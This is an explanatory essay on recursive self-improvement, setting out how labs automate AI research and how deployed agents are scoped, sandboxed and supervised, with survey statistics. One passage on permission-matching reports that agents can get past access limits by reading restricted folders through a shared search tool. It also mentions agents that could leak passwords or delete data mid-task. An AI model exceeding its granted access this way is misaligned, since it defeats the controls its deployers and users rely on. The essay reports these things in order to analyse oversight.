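# Will AI agents build their own successors, or stay products with limited tasks?

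## What it would mean for an AI to build its successor

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools. It takes an action, such as searching a database or running a program, reads the result, and continues until it finishes the job or gives up. Businesses mostly give agents narrow jobs, like answering customers or fixing bugs, and have a person check the work. The companies that develop the models also use agents, and give them a growing share of the work of making the next model. This could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and develop their own successors, each better at doing so than the last. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed a version of this idea in 1965, as *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts.

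### How a company makes a frontier model

A frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, starts as a neural network with adjustable numbers called weights, which at first produce gibberish. In the first major stage, pretraining, engineers collect and clean an enormous body of text and code, and a training program repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at predicting the next word or word fragment. In the process, the network picks up grammar, facts, programming languages and some ability to reason. The resulting model is a poor assistant because it mostly continues whatever text it receives.

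Post-training covers what developers do to the weights afterwards. They typically train the model on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a scorer rates the attempts, and the training program shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. The scorer may be a second model that imitates human preferences, or an automatic check such as tests that code must pass. Capability gains increasingly come from post-training, according to the International AI Safety Report, as summarised in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

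Developers also test intermediate versions for skill and for dangerous or dishonest behaviour, and use the results to decide what to change and whether to release a model. All of this runs on clusters of thousands of specialised chips, and keeping those clusters working is a separate job.

Building an AI model involves more than a list of stages suggests. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work into six categories and more than sixty tasks, some as specific as watching a training run in progress and restoring it when it goes wrong. It doesn't sort the tasks into pretraining and post-training, partly because some of them, like writing experiment code, are part of every stage. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, divides the work more broadly into engineering and research. Engineering is writing the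 code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training; research is deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out what to try next.

An AI that builds its successor would have to do all of this or find a way around some of it. Epoch AI allows that AI systems may not need to write each other summary memos, for instance, and that they may eventually make progress in ways that look nothing like human research. In that case, a list of human tasks would leave out the work that produces the progress.

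### Agents, their scope and their successors

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, counts a model as an agent when it runs in a loop with tools and memory, but not when it only answers a single prompt. The scaffold is the ordinary software around the model, including its instructions, tools, memory and control flow.

The people who deploy a task-scoped agent decide in advance what its goal is, which actions it may take and when a human must review its work. A retailer might let an agent look up orders and issue refunds below a set amount, and require it to pass everything else to staff. The retailer's limits are set in the scaffold and permissions, not in the model's weights, so the same model could work at a help desk in one deployment and on a training cluster in another.

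The Anthropic essay describes recursive self-improvement in terms of a system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet and is not inevitable. A successor in this sense must be more capable than the model that built it and able to build the next one. Anthropic's wording leaves the second condition implicit, but without it the process would stop after one generation and would hardly be recursive.

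Other writers use "recursive self-improvement" much more loosely. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) applies the term to any process in which AI helps with its own research and development and the improved systems then help more. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) examined 114 papers that used the phrase or a close variant and had run some kind of improvement loop. In 90 of them, the authors called their own loop or system recursive self-improvement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who defined the term in the 2000s, meant an increase in a system's capacity to improve rather than in its performance at some task, which is a stricter standard.

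*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) allows for the work of building a successor to be spread across agents, people, automatic evaluators and computing infrastructure, as long as the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. The work does not have to be done by a single program that rewrites its own code. A rising share of AI work in a laboratory does not, on its own, show that improvements are building on each other in this way.

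### Four questions about autonomy

People who discuss "autonomous" AI research tend to conflate four questions: how long the agent works unaided, who sets its goal, who judges the result, and whether the result makes the next round of improvement better. The answers can differ widely, as they did in an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026. Agents running on the company's Claude model worked for 800 cumulative hours on an open problem in AI safety and designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The result also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so there is little reason to think it made the next Claude a better researcher.

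Task length is the easiest to measure. The independent evaluator METR tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes with a given probability, such as 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Anthropic cites a rise from about four minutes in March 2024 to twelve hours two years later. However, a model that completes twelve-hour tasks may still rely on someone else to come up with them.

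Anthropic compares levels of AI autonomy to the stages of a career at the company. A new employee receives an instruction, such as to fix a broken export button. A more experienced one receives a goal, such as finding out why the network slows under heavy load, and works out the method alone. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that people still had to give Claude the goal but no longer the method, and that Claude's judgement about which goals to choose still had large gaps.

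Judging the work is a separate job from choosing the goal. A manager may set the goal and let an automatic test judge the result, or let an agent pick its own project and then review every result. Chen and colleagues define self-improvement relative to an evaluator, which is whatever assigns a quality score to a piece of work, because "better" has no meaning without one.

The most important question about an AI building its successor is whether its gains compound, and impressive demonstrations often don't show whether they do. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) proposes a usable test, which is whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. An agent that speeds up a thousand programs using the same fixed routine fails this test, even if the speedups are large.

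### Grading the work task by task

Epoch AI rates each task on its list from 0 to 5 by how much of it AI automates. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adopted the scale, with the labels AL0 to AL5.

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | The whole task |
| AL1 | Marginal help with look-ups, brainstorming or polishing text | The same work in the same way as before |
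| AL2 | Assists, with a real speed-up or improvement on parts of the task | Drive most of the work and review all of it |
| AL3 | Collaborates, doing large chunks | Direct closely, make the decisions and join the pieces |
| AL4 | Leads, completing most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct course and approve the output |
| AL5 | Works autonomously from end to end | Little or nothing |

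In *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 吕 (2026) relays an example of AL4 from Anthropic. A data pipeline fails overnight, and an engineer gives Claude the failure report and tells it to fix the problem. Claude reads the logs, finds the cause, writes and tests a repair, reruns the pipeline, compares the results and writes an explanation. Anthropic says that 26% of its AI research and development had reached AL4 in August 2026 and that none of the work it measured had reached AL5, though it concedes that the border between collaborating and leading is subjective.

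The scale grades tasks one at a time, so a company could reach AL5 on most of them while depending completely on people for the few that set the direction of the rest. It also measures the division of labour but not whether improvements compound, so a laboratory with every task at AL5 might still produce models that are no better at research than the last one.

### What improves, and who checks

Chen and colleagues sort the research literature along two axes. One is what the system improves, with four options:

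- its behaviour in use, which includes its answers, its scaffold and any weights it adjusts on the fly;
- its weights, through a training phase on data or rewards that it generates;
- its evaluator, the signal that defines "better";
- the research process itself.

The other axis is how closed the loop is. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, an automatic signal drives the improvement while people audit the outcomes and control deployment. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes without human review.

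They use these axes to separate two processes that are described in the same terms. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator, and it converges. Open-ended recursive self-improvement has no fixed external evaluator, and it changes both the system and the criteria or methods used to improve it. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers are about the bounded kind, typically with a human supervising the loop. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a much smaller sample of 45 systems. Of these, 69% improve against a target that a machine can check, such as a test suite, and the procedure that makes the improvements is almost always a fixed program. Both samples consist of published work, and Chen and colleagues warn that the most advanced practice is inside the leading companies and visible only through what those companies choose to release.

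This contrast does not exactly match Anthropic's definition. If agents built one successor after another while people kept control of the tests that define success, the process would fit Anthropic's definition but still be bounded in the survey's terms. It would also presumably slow down once the models saturated the tests, unless somebody wrote harder ones.

Chen and colleagues themselves point out a further gap, which is that both of their axes take the objective as given. A loop can have a reliable evaluator and improve steadily while working on a question that is no longer worth answering. They therefore split the choice of research direction into two skills. One is judging whether a proposed direction is sound, which resembles other kinds of checking and has benchmarks. The other is coming up with candidate questions and noticing when one is no longer worth pursuing. This skill is needed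 first, and nobody yet has a way to measure it.

### The five-level roadmap

In September 2026 thirty-five Chinese researchers, some of them from ByteDance, Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Lab, published a roadmap called *The Last AI Built by Humans*. It ranks systems by how much control the AI has over its own improvement. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) sets out the levels:

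1. The AI carries out upgrades that people designed.
2. It diagnoses its own weak spots and decides how to fix them.
3. It decides what to learn next.
4. It decides how to adapt after deployment.
5. It redesigns the improvement process itself.

The researchers placed 491 existing papers on this ladder. About three quarters (75.4%) fell at Levels 1 and 2, and 5.9% at Level 5. The levels describe the kind of mechanism a paper studies, so a small program that rewrites its own update rule can be at Level 5 and still be far from able to produce a frontier model. Sustained gains across successive generations of models remain an open problem.

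At Level 5, people may also still set the objectives, protect the evaluations, grant access to resources and veto releases. The AI companies' safety policies instead base their thresholds on how much work AI replaces and how fast progress becomes, so a system could reach Level 5, the top of the roadmap, without meeting any of them. OpenAI's most severe threshold includes sustained generation-to-generation improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent work took in 2024. Anthropic's refers to replacing its whole research staff at competitive cost, or to a sharp acceleration from automated research. Google DeepMind's refers to fully automating a team that works on AI capabilities.

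### Hard cases

Some agents edit their own scaffold while their weights stay fixed. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, tests each modification to itself empirically and keeps an archive of variants to build on. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) notes that researchers who work on software agents now call such loops recursive self-improvement. The label has some merit, because if the scaffold contains the routine that proposes changes, a better scaffold produces better changes later, and the loop passes the compounding test. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) distinguishes optimisation of a single task, lasting improvement of a system, and recursive self-improvement. Scaffold editing could be any of the three, depending on what the agent keeps and what it is free to rewrite. Even when it is recursive, it does not count as building a successor, because it produces no new model and still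 depends on what the old weights can do. It may well help with building one, since Chen and colleagues cite work in which better search software substituted for a larger model.

An agent that trains a model weaker than itself has not built a successor either, because the weaker model cannot take over its work. Experiments often use small models to keep costs down. They show that an agent can carry out stages of the work, and a recipe that works on a small model sometimes works on a large one. Somebody still has to apply the recipe at scale and confirm that the larger model is better at research. A-Evolve-Training, which Chen and colleagues consider the closest published system to a closed loop of model development, ran the post-training of a 30-billion-parameter model for several weeks without human intervention, but people had specified the objective and the space of options to search.

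The best-known claim from a company is about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in early 2026. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, called it the company's first model that was "instrumental in creating itself", but went on to describe a more modest role. The Codex team used early versions of the model to debug its training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results and evaluations. *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code*, a news report from launch day, objected to headlines saying the model "built itself" and noted that other software firms already used AI for similar tasks.

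That objection seems right. These are real parts of model development and appear on Epoch AI's task list, but the announcement describes the model as a tool the team used and does not claim that it chose the design or the training method. The case counts as AI research automation. It would also fit the loose definition in *From AGI to ASI*, since the early versions sped up work on the later one, but it falls well short of Anthropic's definition.

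The hardest case is an agent whose only instruction is to make a better model. A person has set the goal, but the agent would still have to decide what "better" means in practice, which experiments deserve the computing time, which results to trust and when to drop an approach. People still supply that research judgement today. If the agent made those decisions and produced a more capable model that could do the same in turn, it would have built its successor "fully autonomously", even if people set the goal, paid for the chips and kept the power to block a release. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly argues that strong recursive self-improvement need not mean complete independence from human resources, but that anyone who claims it must specify how much human involvement remains and where. The agent's work would not count if the instruction came with a fixed benchmark, a starting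 model and a menu of permitted changes, because the people who wrote those would have done much of the design.

### Why both outcomes can happen at once

The claim that agents will build their successors is about what happens inside at least one well-equipped laboratory, while the claim that products will stay limited to specific tasks is about what most customers deploy. A company could sell an agent that handles refunds under tight limits and run the same model on its own cluster with broad permissions and an open-ended goal. As The Rundown AI observes, an agent that never leaves the laboratory can still shape later models before any public release.

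Both claims could also turn out false. Anthropic describes one scenario in which capabilities stop improving while today's models spread through the economy. Customers might then give agents steadily wider responsibilities, even though no agents were building successors. In another, AI does most of the development work while people still choose directions and judge results. Progress would be fast but would not meet the definition of recursive self-improvement.

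To assess whether AI could build its successors, Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, imagines firing the leading company's entire technical staff and measuring how much its progress slows. She would call AI research fully automated if the slowdown were under 25%, a figure she admits is arbitrary. A much earlier milestone, which she calls adequacy, is reached when the slowdown first drops below 100%, meaning that AI can make some progress alone. No company is likely to run this experiment, so the evidence will be indirect. AL5 ratings on the choice of research direction would be strong evidence, as would several consecutive model generations that each needed less human work than the last. Tests of whole research projects also help. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, reported that agents trying to match a recent human-devised training technique achieved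 at most 15% of its gains. A rising share of AI-written code is weaker evidence, because people could still be making every important choice.

For products, the main indicators are the permissions customers grant, the number of steps an agent takes before a person reviews its work, and whether deployers specify the goal in full or leave it open-ended. How permissions change as models improve is more informative than sales figures for narrow agents, which are weak evidence of what happens inside the laboratories. If customers still restrict agents tightly after models become far more capable, then something other than capability is limiting the agents' scope, such as liability or the harm mistakes could cause, and a better model will not by itself remove that limit.

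## How deployed agents are scoped, built and supervised

Organisations rarely publish what their agents are allowed to do or how often a person checks them. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account, based on questioning the engineers who build such systems. Most of the agents it describes are limited to specific tasks, and usually the order of the stages is fixed too.

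### The interviews and the survey

The researchers, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, gathered their data between April and November 2025. They interviewed 20 teams for 30 to 90 minutes each. Fourteen teams had an agent in full production and six were running a final pilot. Fifteen worked for established organisations and five for startups.

A 47-question online survey drew another 306 valid responses from people who build agents. The main results cover only the 86 responses that described a system in production or in a pilot. Of the 35 respondents who reported user numbers, about a quarter had systems with between tens of thousands and more than a million users a day.

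Respondents could skip questions, so many of the percentages are based on far fewer than 86 answers. Several of the findings about how the agents work internally come from the 20 interviews rather than the survey.

| Finding | Result | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs at most ten steps before it needs user input | 68% | 60 survey answers |
| Agent runs fewer than five steps before it needs user input | 47% | 60 survey answers |
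| Main users are people, not other software | 92.5% | 67 survey answers |
| People check outputs as part of evaluation | 74% | 31 survey answers |
| Another model judges outputs | 52% | 31 survey answers |
| Agent follows a predefined workflow | 16 of 20 | Interviews |
| Underlying model is proprietary | 17 of 20 | Interviews |
| Team uses the model without further training | 14 of 20 | Interviews |
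| Team has no benchmark (a set of test tasks with expected answers) | 15 of 20 | Interviews |

The step figures are an indirect measure of supervision. Pan and colleagues asked respondents how many steps could run "until user input is required", but present the answers as steps before a human intervenes. The user could be anyone or anything that consumes the agent's output. Employees, who use 52% of the systems, are in a good position to catch mistakes, but 40% of the systems serve outside customers. An agent that answers a customer after three steps and waits for the next message has a low count even if nobody has reviewed anything. Steps also vary in size, since one might be a database look-up and another a rewrite of a whole file.

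The 74% figure for human evaluation should also be read with caution, because it covers both development, when experts help write test questions and grade the answers, and live use, when they approve or correct what the agent proposes. It does not mean that a person reads every output in three quarters of the systems.

Most teams build agents to save time. Of 66 respondents, 80% gave higher productivity as a reason and 72% gave fewer hours of human work, while only 12% gave reducing risk. The most common fields were technology, finance and corporate services. Two thirds of 53 respondents could wait minutes or longer for a result. Interviewees said that an agent that takes five minutes is still more than ten times faster than giving the job to a colleague. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams could run their agent in the background, which also gives someone time to check the work.

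### An insurance agent, stage by stage

One interviewed team, which Pan and colleagues call C01, built an agent that helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment. Nurses would otherwise have to work through the insurance details on top of their main job.

The agent goes through three stages in a fixed order: it looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and identifies risks in the case. Within each stage, the model works alone and makes real decisions. To judge medical necessity, for example, it has to work out which parts of the patient's record matter and whether they support the request, and a wrong answer could delay the patient's care.

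The team, however, has already made most of the decisions that define the job. It decided that these three questions are the right ones, that coverage comes first, and that the agent's work ends once it has dealt with the risks. The model can't switch halfway through to researching a different treatment, even if that would serve the patient better. In effect, the team took an existing office procedure and gave the model the work within each step, which is how Pan and colleagues describe many of the workflows they saw. Some of these have more than twenty subtasks, and each agent's team specifies what information it retrieves for each subtask.

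The team also had a second model score its confidence in each response. Experts check the low-confidence responses and a random sample of the high-confidence ones. This saves expert time, but it depends on the second model giving low scores to the first model's errors. If both models misread the same policy clause, the error would get through unless the response was in the random sample.

Better tests would help, but medical insurance has no suitable public data, so the team spent months collecting and labelling its own. Once the agent is live, the team may learn of a mistake only after it has caused a financial loss or delayed a patient's approval.

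### An agent that explores freely

Only one interviewed team, C09, lets its agent explore without constraints on how it does the job. The agent migrates code from one version of Spark, a widely used data-processing system, to another. It writes and tests changes in a sandbox, a copy of the real environment, so its mistakes do no damage. Changes reach the real code only after passing automated checks.

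The team can let the agent choose its own approach because it can check the result automatically. If the agent tries a bad approach, the code fails to compile or fails its tests, and the agent can try again, using some more computing time. Pan and colleagues point out that such quick, automatic verification is rare outside programming. The insurance team has nothing like it, which probably explains the difference between the two designs better than any difference in the models' abilities.

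Even C09's agent has limited freedom. It chooses how to migrate the code, but people decided that the migration was worth doing and set up the tests used to judge whether the agent has succeeded.

### How teams limit an agent

The simplest limit is read-only access, which six of the interviewed teams use. The agent can search logs, documents or databases, but its credentials do not let it change anything. One such agent investigates outages in a company's software, writes a bug report and proposes a plan for an engineer to carry out. The main danger is that the engineer believes a wrong report. Read-only access does not protect secrets, though, and 69% of the surveyed systems for which respondents answered a question about data retrieve confidential or sensitive information.

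Three teams use sandboxes, as C09 does, so that an agent can write and run code without touching live systems. The output needs a good test before it leaves the sandbox. Without one, somebody still has to read all of it, and the agent's freedom inside the sandbox saves less work.

A wrapper interface is a layer of ordinary software between the agent and the real tools. If an agent needs to inspect a server, the team could give it a full command line, which would also let it delete files, or write a small function that fetches the error log and give the agent only that. With the second option, the agent cannot delete anything, whatever the model outputs, because the wrapper contains no function for deleting. One team built such a layer around its production tools. The drawback is that engineers must foresee every operation the agent will need.

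Another team gives each agent the same permissions as its user, so an agent working for a junior employee can open only what that employee could open. The team told Pan and colleagues that this remains hard to enforce. Agents can get around the restrictions when their tools and documents have conflicting permissions. For instance, if a shared search tool can read a folder that the employee cannot, the agent might retrieve the contents through the tool.

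A cruder control is to cap the number of steps or model calls, which teams commonly do, usually by rule of thumb. A cap limits costs and waiting times. It also stops an agent from building on an early mistake for hours, which matters because longer tasks fail more often. But it doesn't make any individual step safer, so an agent can still delete a database in one step.

Teams also write limits into the agent's instructions. Agents that deal with outside clients often have very long prompts, full of accumulated rules and exceptions. These instructions are weaker than the other limits because they work only if the model follows them, whereas withholding a permission blocks an action whatever the model does.

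The remaining method is required approval, in which the agent proposes an action and a person decides whether it goes ahead. *RecSys Factory* (2026) describes an example from systems that recommend content or products at the scale of the Chinese internet company Tencent. Under its design principle of "autonomy at decision points, not over pipelines", an agent analyses a problem and proposes to override a setting, and the human operator decides. The budget for each line of business is three to six person-months of engineering for setup, plus 40 to 80 hours of human review every month. Some of the other checks, such as code review by an engineer, are team conventions that the platform makes easy to follow but does not enforce.

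Human approval is a weak safeguard when people approve actions without looking closely. In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Reviewing the code later doesn't fix this, because an agent can expose a password or delete data while it works and leave no trace in the finished code. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't, so awareness of the danger is evidently not enough. The sample is not representative, and people may misreport their own habits, though few seem likely to exaggerate their carelessness.

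Part of the problem is that the person approving an agent's actions usually also wants the job done. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that agents that ask their users for permission blur the line between user and overseer. An engineer in a hurry to finish a repair is poorly placed to judge whether the agent doing it is acting safely. Limits enforced through access permissions or sandboxes don't depend on anyone's patience, so they seem a better first defence against dangerous actions.

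### Why teams choose narrow designs

The teams' main reason is reliability. When 29 respondents ranked their challenges, 38% put core technical performance first, a category that includes reliability, robustness and scale. Pan and colleagues explain that teams still get agents into production by restricting the environment the model works in, which makes up for its unreliability. An agent too erratic to run a claims department may do well enough at looking up coverage, especially if an expert reviews the doubtful cases. Many teams also deploy to their own employees first, because mistakes there do less harm and colleagues can correct them.

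Several teams found that errors became more common as tasks grew more complex, particularly when the agent had to combine different kinds of data. Others had to fit their agent into old software with its own security and compliance rules, which limited what the agent could do. A better model would not remove all of these obstacles, because a bank's old payment system, for example, would be just as awkward to work with.

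A new model can make an agent worse for a while, because teams write their prompts, tests and scaffolds around the behavior of a particular model, and an upgrade can break them. For this reason, one team that builds a software development assistant had to keep older models running alongside the new ones. Of 22 survey respondents, 59% reported that their system combines several models, though teams also do this for other reasons, such as sending easy work to a cheaper model or handling speech.

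The same worry discourages teams from training models. Fine-tuning takes a lot of effort, and a team may have to repeat it whenever the underlying model changes. Of the six interviewed teams that used further training, five fine-tuned on examples, and three of those did so only for selected clients. One, which works on biomedical research, used a model trained with reinforcement learning. Most of the other interviewed teams write instructions for a leading proprietary model and revise them by hand. In the survey, only 9% of 53 respondents used software that optimises prompts automatically.

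Deployed agents are a long way from recursive self-improvement. They do not update their own weights, and people write most of their instructions. They usually improve because an outside company has released a better model or an engineer has improved the scaffold.

Teams also like to understand what they have built. Seventeen of the 20 interviewed teams wrote their own scaffold instead of adopting a ready-made framework, and two had started with a framework and abandoned it. They said that an agent's basic loop is easy to program, and that their own code fits better with internal systems and security rules.

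Research systems and prototypes run for more steps than deployed agents. When Pan and colleagues added them to the sample, bringing it to 89 answers, more agents fell into the categories of tens of steps or no explicit limit. They conclude that teams tighten control as they move to production. The interviews support this, since practitioners described their limits as deliberate. But the survey compared different systems at one time instead of following the same systems through development. Projects that need long stretches of autonomy may fail to reach production, which would produce the same pattern even if no team tightened control.

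### How far the findings generalise

The samples are small. Even if the 60 people who answered the question about steps were a random sample, the 68% figure would be uncertain by about 12 percentage points in either direction. For the 31 answers on evaluation, the uncertainty would be around 15 points.

The samples were also not random. The researchers found their interviewees through professional networks and agent-focused events, and advertised the survey at Berkeley conferences, in an online course and on social media. The interviewed teams are mostly in the Americas, and their employers had to allow them to take part. A company with an unusually autonomous and valuable agent might well refuse. The study covers systems that reached a pilot or beyond, so it can't show which designs fail most often. The researchers relied on what engineers reported and did not inspect the systems directly.

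Pan and colleagues accept most of this and advise against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. They present the study as a picture of leading practice. The interviews are stronger evidence of why teams limit their agents than the survey is of how many do, because interviewees gave the same explanations in fields as different as insurance and software maintenance.

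The bigger problem is that the interviewed teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, which were state of the art in 2025 but have since been overtaken. The study also covers only systems with real users, so it provides little evidence about the agents that AI companies use in their own research.

### What has changed in 2026

Large companies now use agents more widely. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026, found that 40% of respondents at companies with revenues above a billion dollars were scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. The figure for smaller organisations stayed at 22%. No single function, such as IT or marketing, had more than 12% of its AI-using respondents reporting agents at scale. McKinsey advises companies on AI, and its survey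 measures how widely agents are used, not how much freedom they have.

Official statistics suggest slower adoption across business as a whole. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which draws on a nationally representative survey by the US Census Bureau, reports that 18% of American firms used AI of any kind in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Two thirds of those firms used it only to assist with tasks. A study of agents in production therefore describes a minority of the firms that use AI, which are themselves a minority of all firms, at least as of that period.

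*Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) is the closest 2026 counterpart to the Berkeley interviews. It draws on interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies about AI in software engineering. It places each company on a scale from Level 0, where individuals use AI tools without the organisation's involvement, to Level 5, where agents monitor, repair and regenerate software by themselves. Seven companies had reached Level 1, the use of AI assistants, in production. Four were at Level 2, where agents are responsible for specific tasks such as reviewing code or analysing faults. One was at Level 3, where several agents divide up a larger job under human direction. None had reached Levels 4 or 5.

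At all four Level 2 companies, a person still had to verify the work. Four of the 12 companies had tried more in experiments than they used in production. At one firm in a safety-regulated field, agents could break down product malfunction scenarios, rate their severity and draw up a table of requirements. The firm could not use them routinely for this work because the rules require documented limits on a tool's behaviour, and the agents were too inconsistent to meet that requirement. Another firm reported that its code-review agents had cut the time to fix bugs from days or weeks to hours, but it kept broader automation out of production. The sample is tiny and favours companies interested in AI, but it matches the 2025 study's main point that the need to check agents' work limits their use even on tasks they can do.

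Agents seem to be gaining more power to act. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examines 177,436 publicly available tools that connect agents to other software through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. Some tools only let an agent read or analyse information, while others let it act by editing files, sending messages or making payments. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of downloads going to tools that let agents act rose from 27% to 65%, and from 21% to 71% among tools from registered companies. Much of the growth came from tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer, which are harder to restrict than a single-purpose tool.

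This looks like a move away from the read-only designs that six of the interviewed teams preferred. However, Stein counted downloads and could not see whether anyone used the tools, or under what supervision. An agent with a tool for sending emails, for example, may still need a person to approve them. Stein also warns that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out. About 90% of the downloads were for software and IT work.

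Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 actions that agents took through the company's public interface for developers in late 2025 and early 2026. It estimated that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% had a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

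These numbers also have weaknesses. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic could see single actions but not whole sessions. An agent that takes thousands of small steps counts for far more than one that takes five. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering. The results can't be compared with the 68% from the earlier survey, because an agent could run for hundreds of steps and still have a person involved somewhere. Neither Anthropic nor Stein nor McKinsey measured how many steps agents took between reviews, so it is unclear whether the typical limit has changed since 2025.

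*Enterprise AI Agent Adoption Hinges on Guardrails, Caylent Finds* (Millares, 2026) reports that 59.5% of respondents to a survey by Caylent, a company that sells cloud services, claimed their organisations already run agents autonomously in production. That is hard to reconcile with the 12 companies above, none of which had reached the more autonomous levels. The survey and the interviews may be describing different things. An agent that restarts a crashed server under a preset policy, for example, acts without asking anyone but is still task-scoped. Caylent also has a commercial interest in the subject, so its figure deserves less weight than the interviews.

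Caylent's survey is more believable on the conditions that businesses attach to agents' autonomy. Campus Technology's *Agentic AI Moves from Pilot Phase to Production* (2026) reports that 98% of the business leaders surveyed would let agents change production systems autonomously under specific conditions, and 83% rated stronger guardrails as at least as important as model intelligence for speeding up adoption. These guardrails include approval gates, automated tests, audit logs and ways to undo a change. Wu and colleagues got similar answers when they asked developers what would persuade them to give their agents more autonomy. The developers wanted agents to be reliable, but more than half of their responses also called for agents that stay within set bounds, show what they are doing, or can have their actions reversed.

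## Whether the limits on deployed agents will last

Teams that deploy agents mostly say they restrict them because the agents are unreliable. If that is the only reason, the restrictions are temporary. As models make fewer mistakes, teams will let agents run longer between checks, and an agent that now looks up insurance coverage may eventually run the claims department.

The other view is that organisations limit agents for much the same reasons they limit competent people. A bank doesn't let a trusted cashier approve mortgages, and a builder with a spotless record still works from a drawing. Somebody has to answer for the result, and the customer wants to know in advance what it will be. If so, better models would improve how well agents do their current tasks without adding much to the range of tasks they are given.

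The argument that the limits on deployed agents are temporary depends on how quickly errors add up over a long task and how quickly models' error rates are falling.

### How errors add up

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps. The chance of completing n steps without a mistake is then pⁿ. At 99% per step, the agent completes ten steps about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰), but 100 steps only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). To complete 100 steps 90% of the time, it must get each step right about 99.9% of the time (0.9^(1/100)).

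| Success per step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps | Steps it can take before success drops below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 2 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 10 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 105 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 1,053 |

Cutting the error rate to a tenth lets the agent take about ten times as many steps. By this arithmetic, a limit of ten steps suits an agent that gets 99% of its steps right, and the limit should rise as models improve. Most of the systems that Pan and colleagues surveyed stop for user input within ten steps. The survey didn't measure errors per step, though, so the match may be a coincidence.

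Real agents break the independence assumption, often to their advantage. A coding agent that writes a faulty line may see the program crash, read the error message and fix the line. If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its steps but repairs nine out of ten of those mistakes, only 0.1% of its steps do lasting damage, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. METR's original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), attributes the growth in the length of tasks that models can complete mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with improved reasoning and tool use.

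An agent can only fix a mistake it detects. If it opens the wrong patient's record, it can carry out every later step perfectly and still produce a worthless answer without triggering an error. Extra steps don't help, because they build on the same mistake.

Failures also cluster in particular tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes an agent running on GPT-5 that attempted tasks an expert would finish in 90 minutes to three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had been equally likely to fail on any task, nearly all of them would have had mixed results. A business can find the kinds of task an agent always gets right and give it only those, which is a reason to keep the scope narrow even for an agent with a mediocre average success rate.

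### How METR measures time horizons

METR first establishes how long each test task takes a person. For most tasks, it pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the work as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. The AI agent then attempts each task six times. Software scores the attempts, and human reviewers check any that look like cheating. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that gives the probability of success for a task of any length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that probability is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it is 80%.

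The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent works for 12 hours. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. The people are new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day, so someone who already knew the code might need far less time.

The measurements have become less reliable as models have improved. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a suite of 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more. METR timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. It warns that results above 16 hours are unreliable. The results also depend increasingly on how METR analyses them. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), fixing one modelling mistake lowered the estimated 50% horizons of recent models by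 up to 20%.

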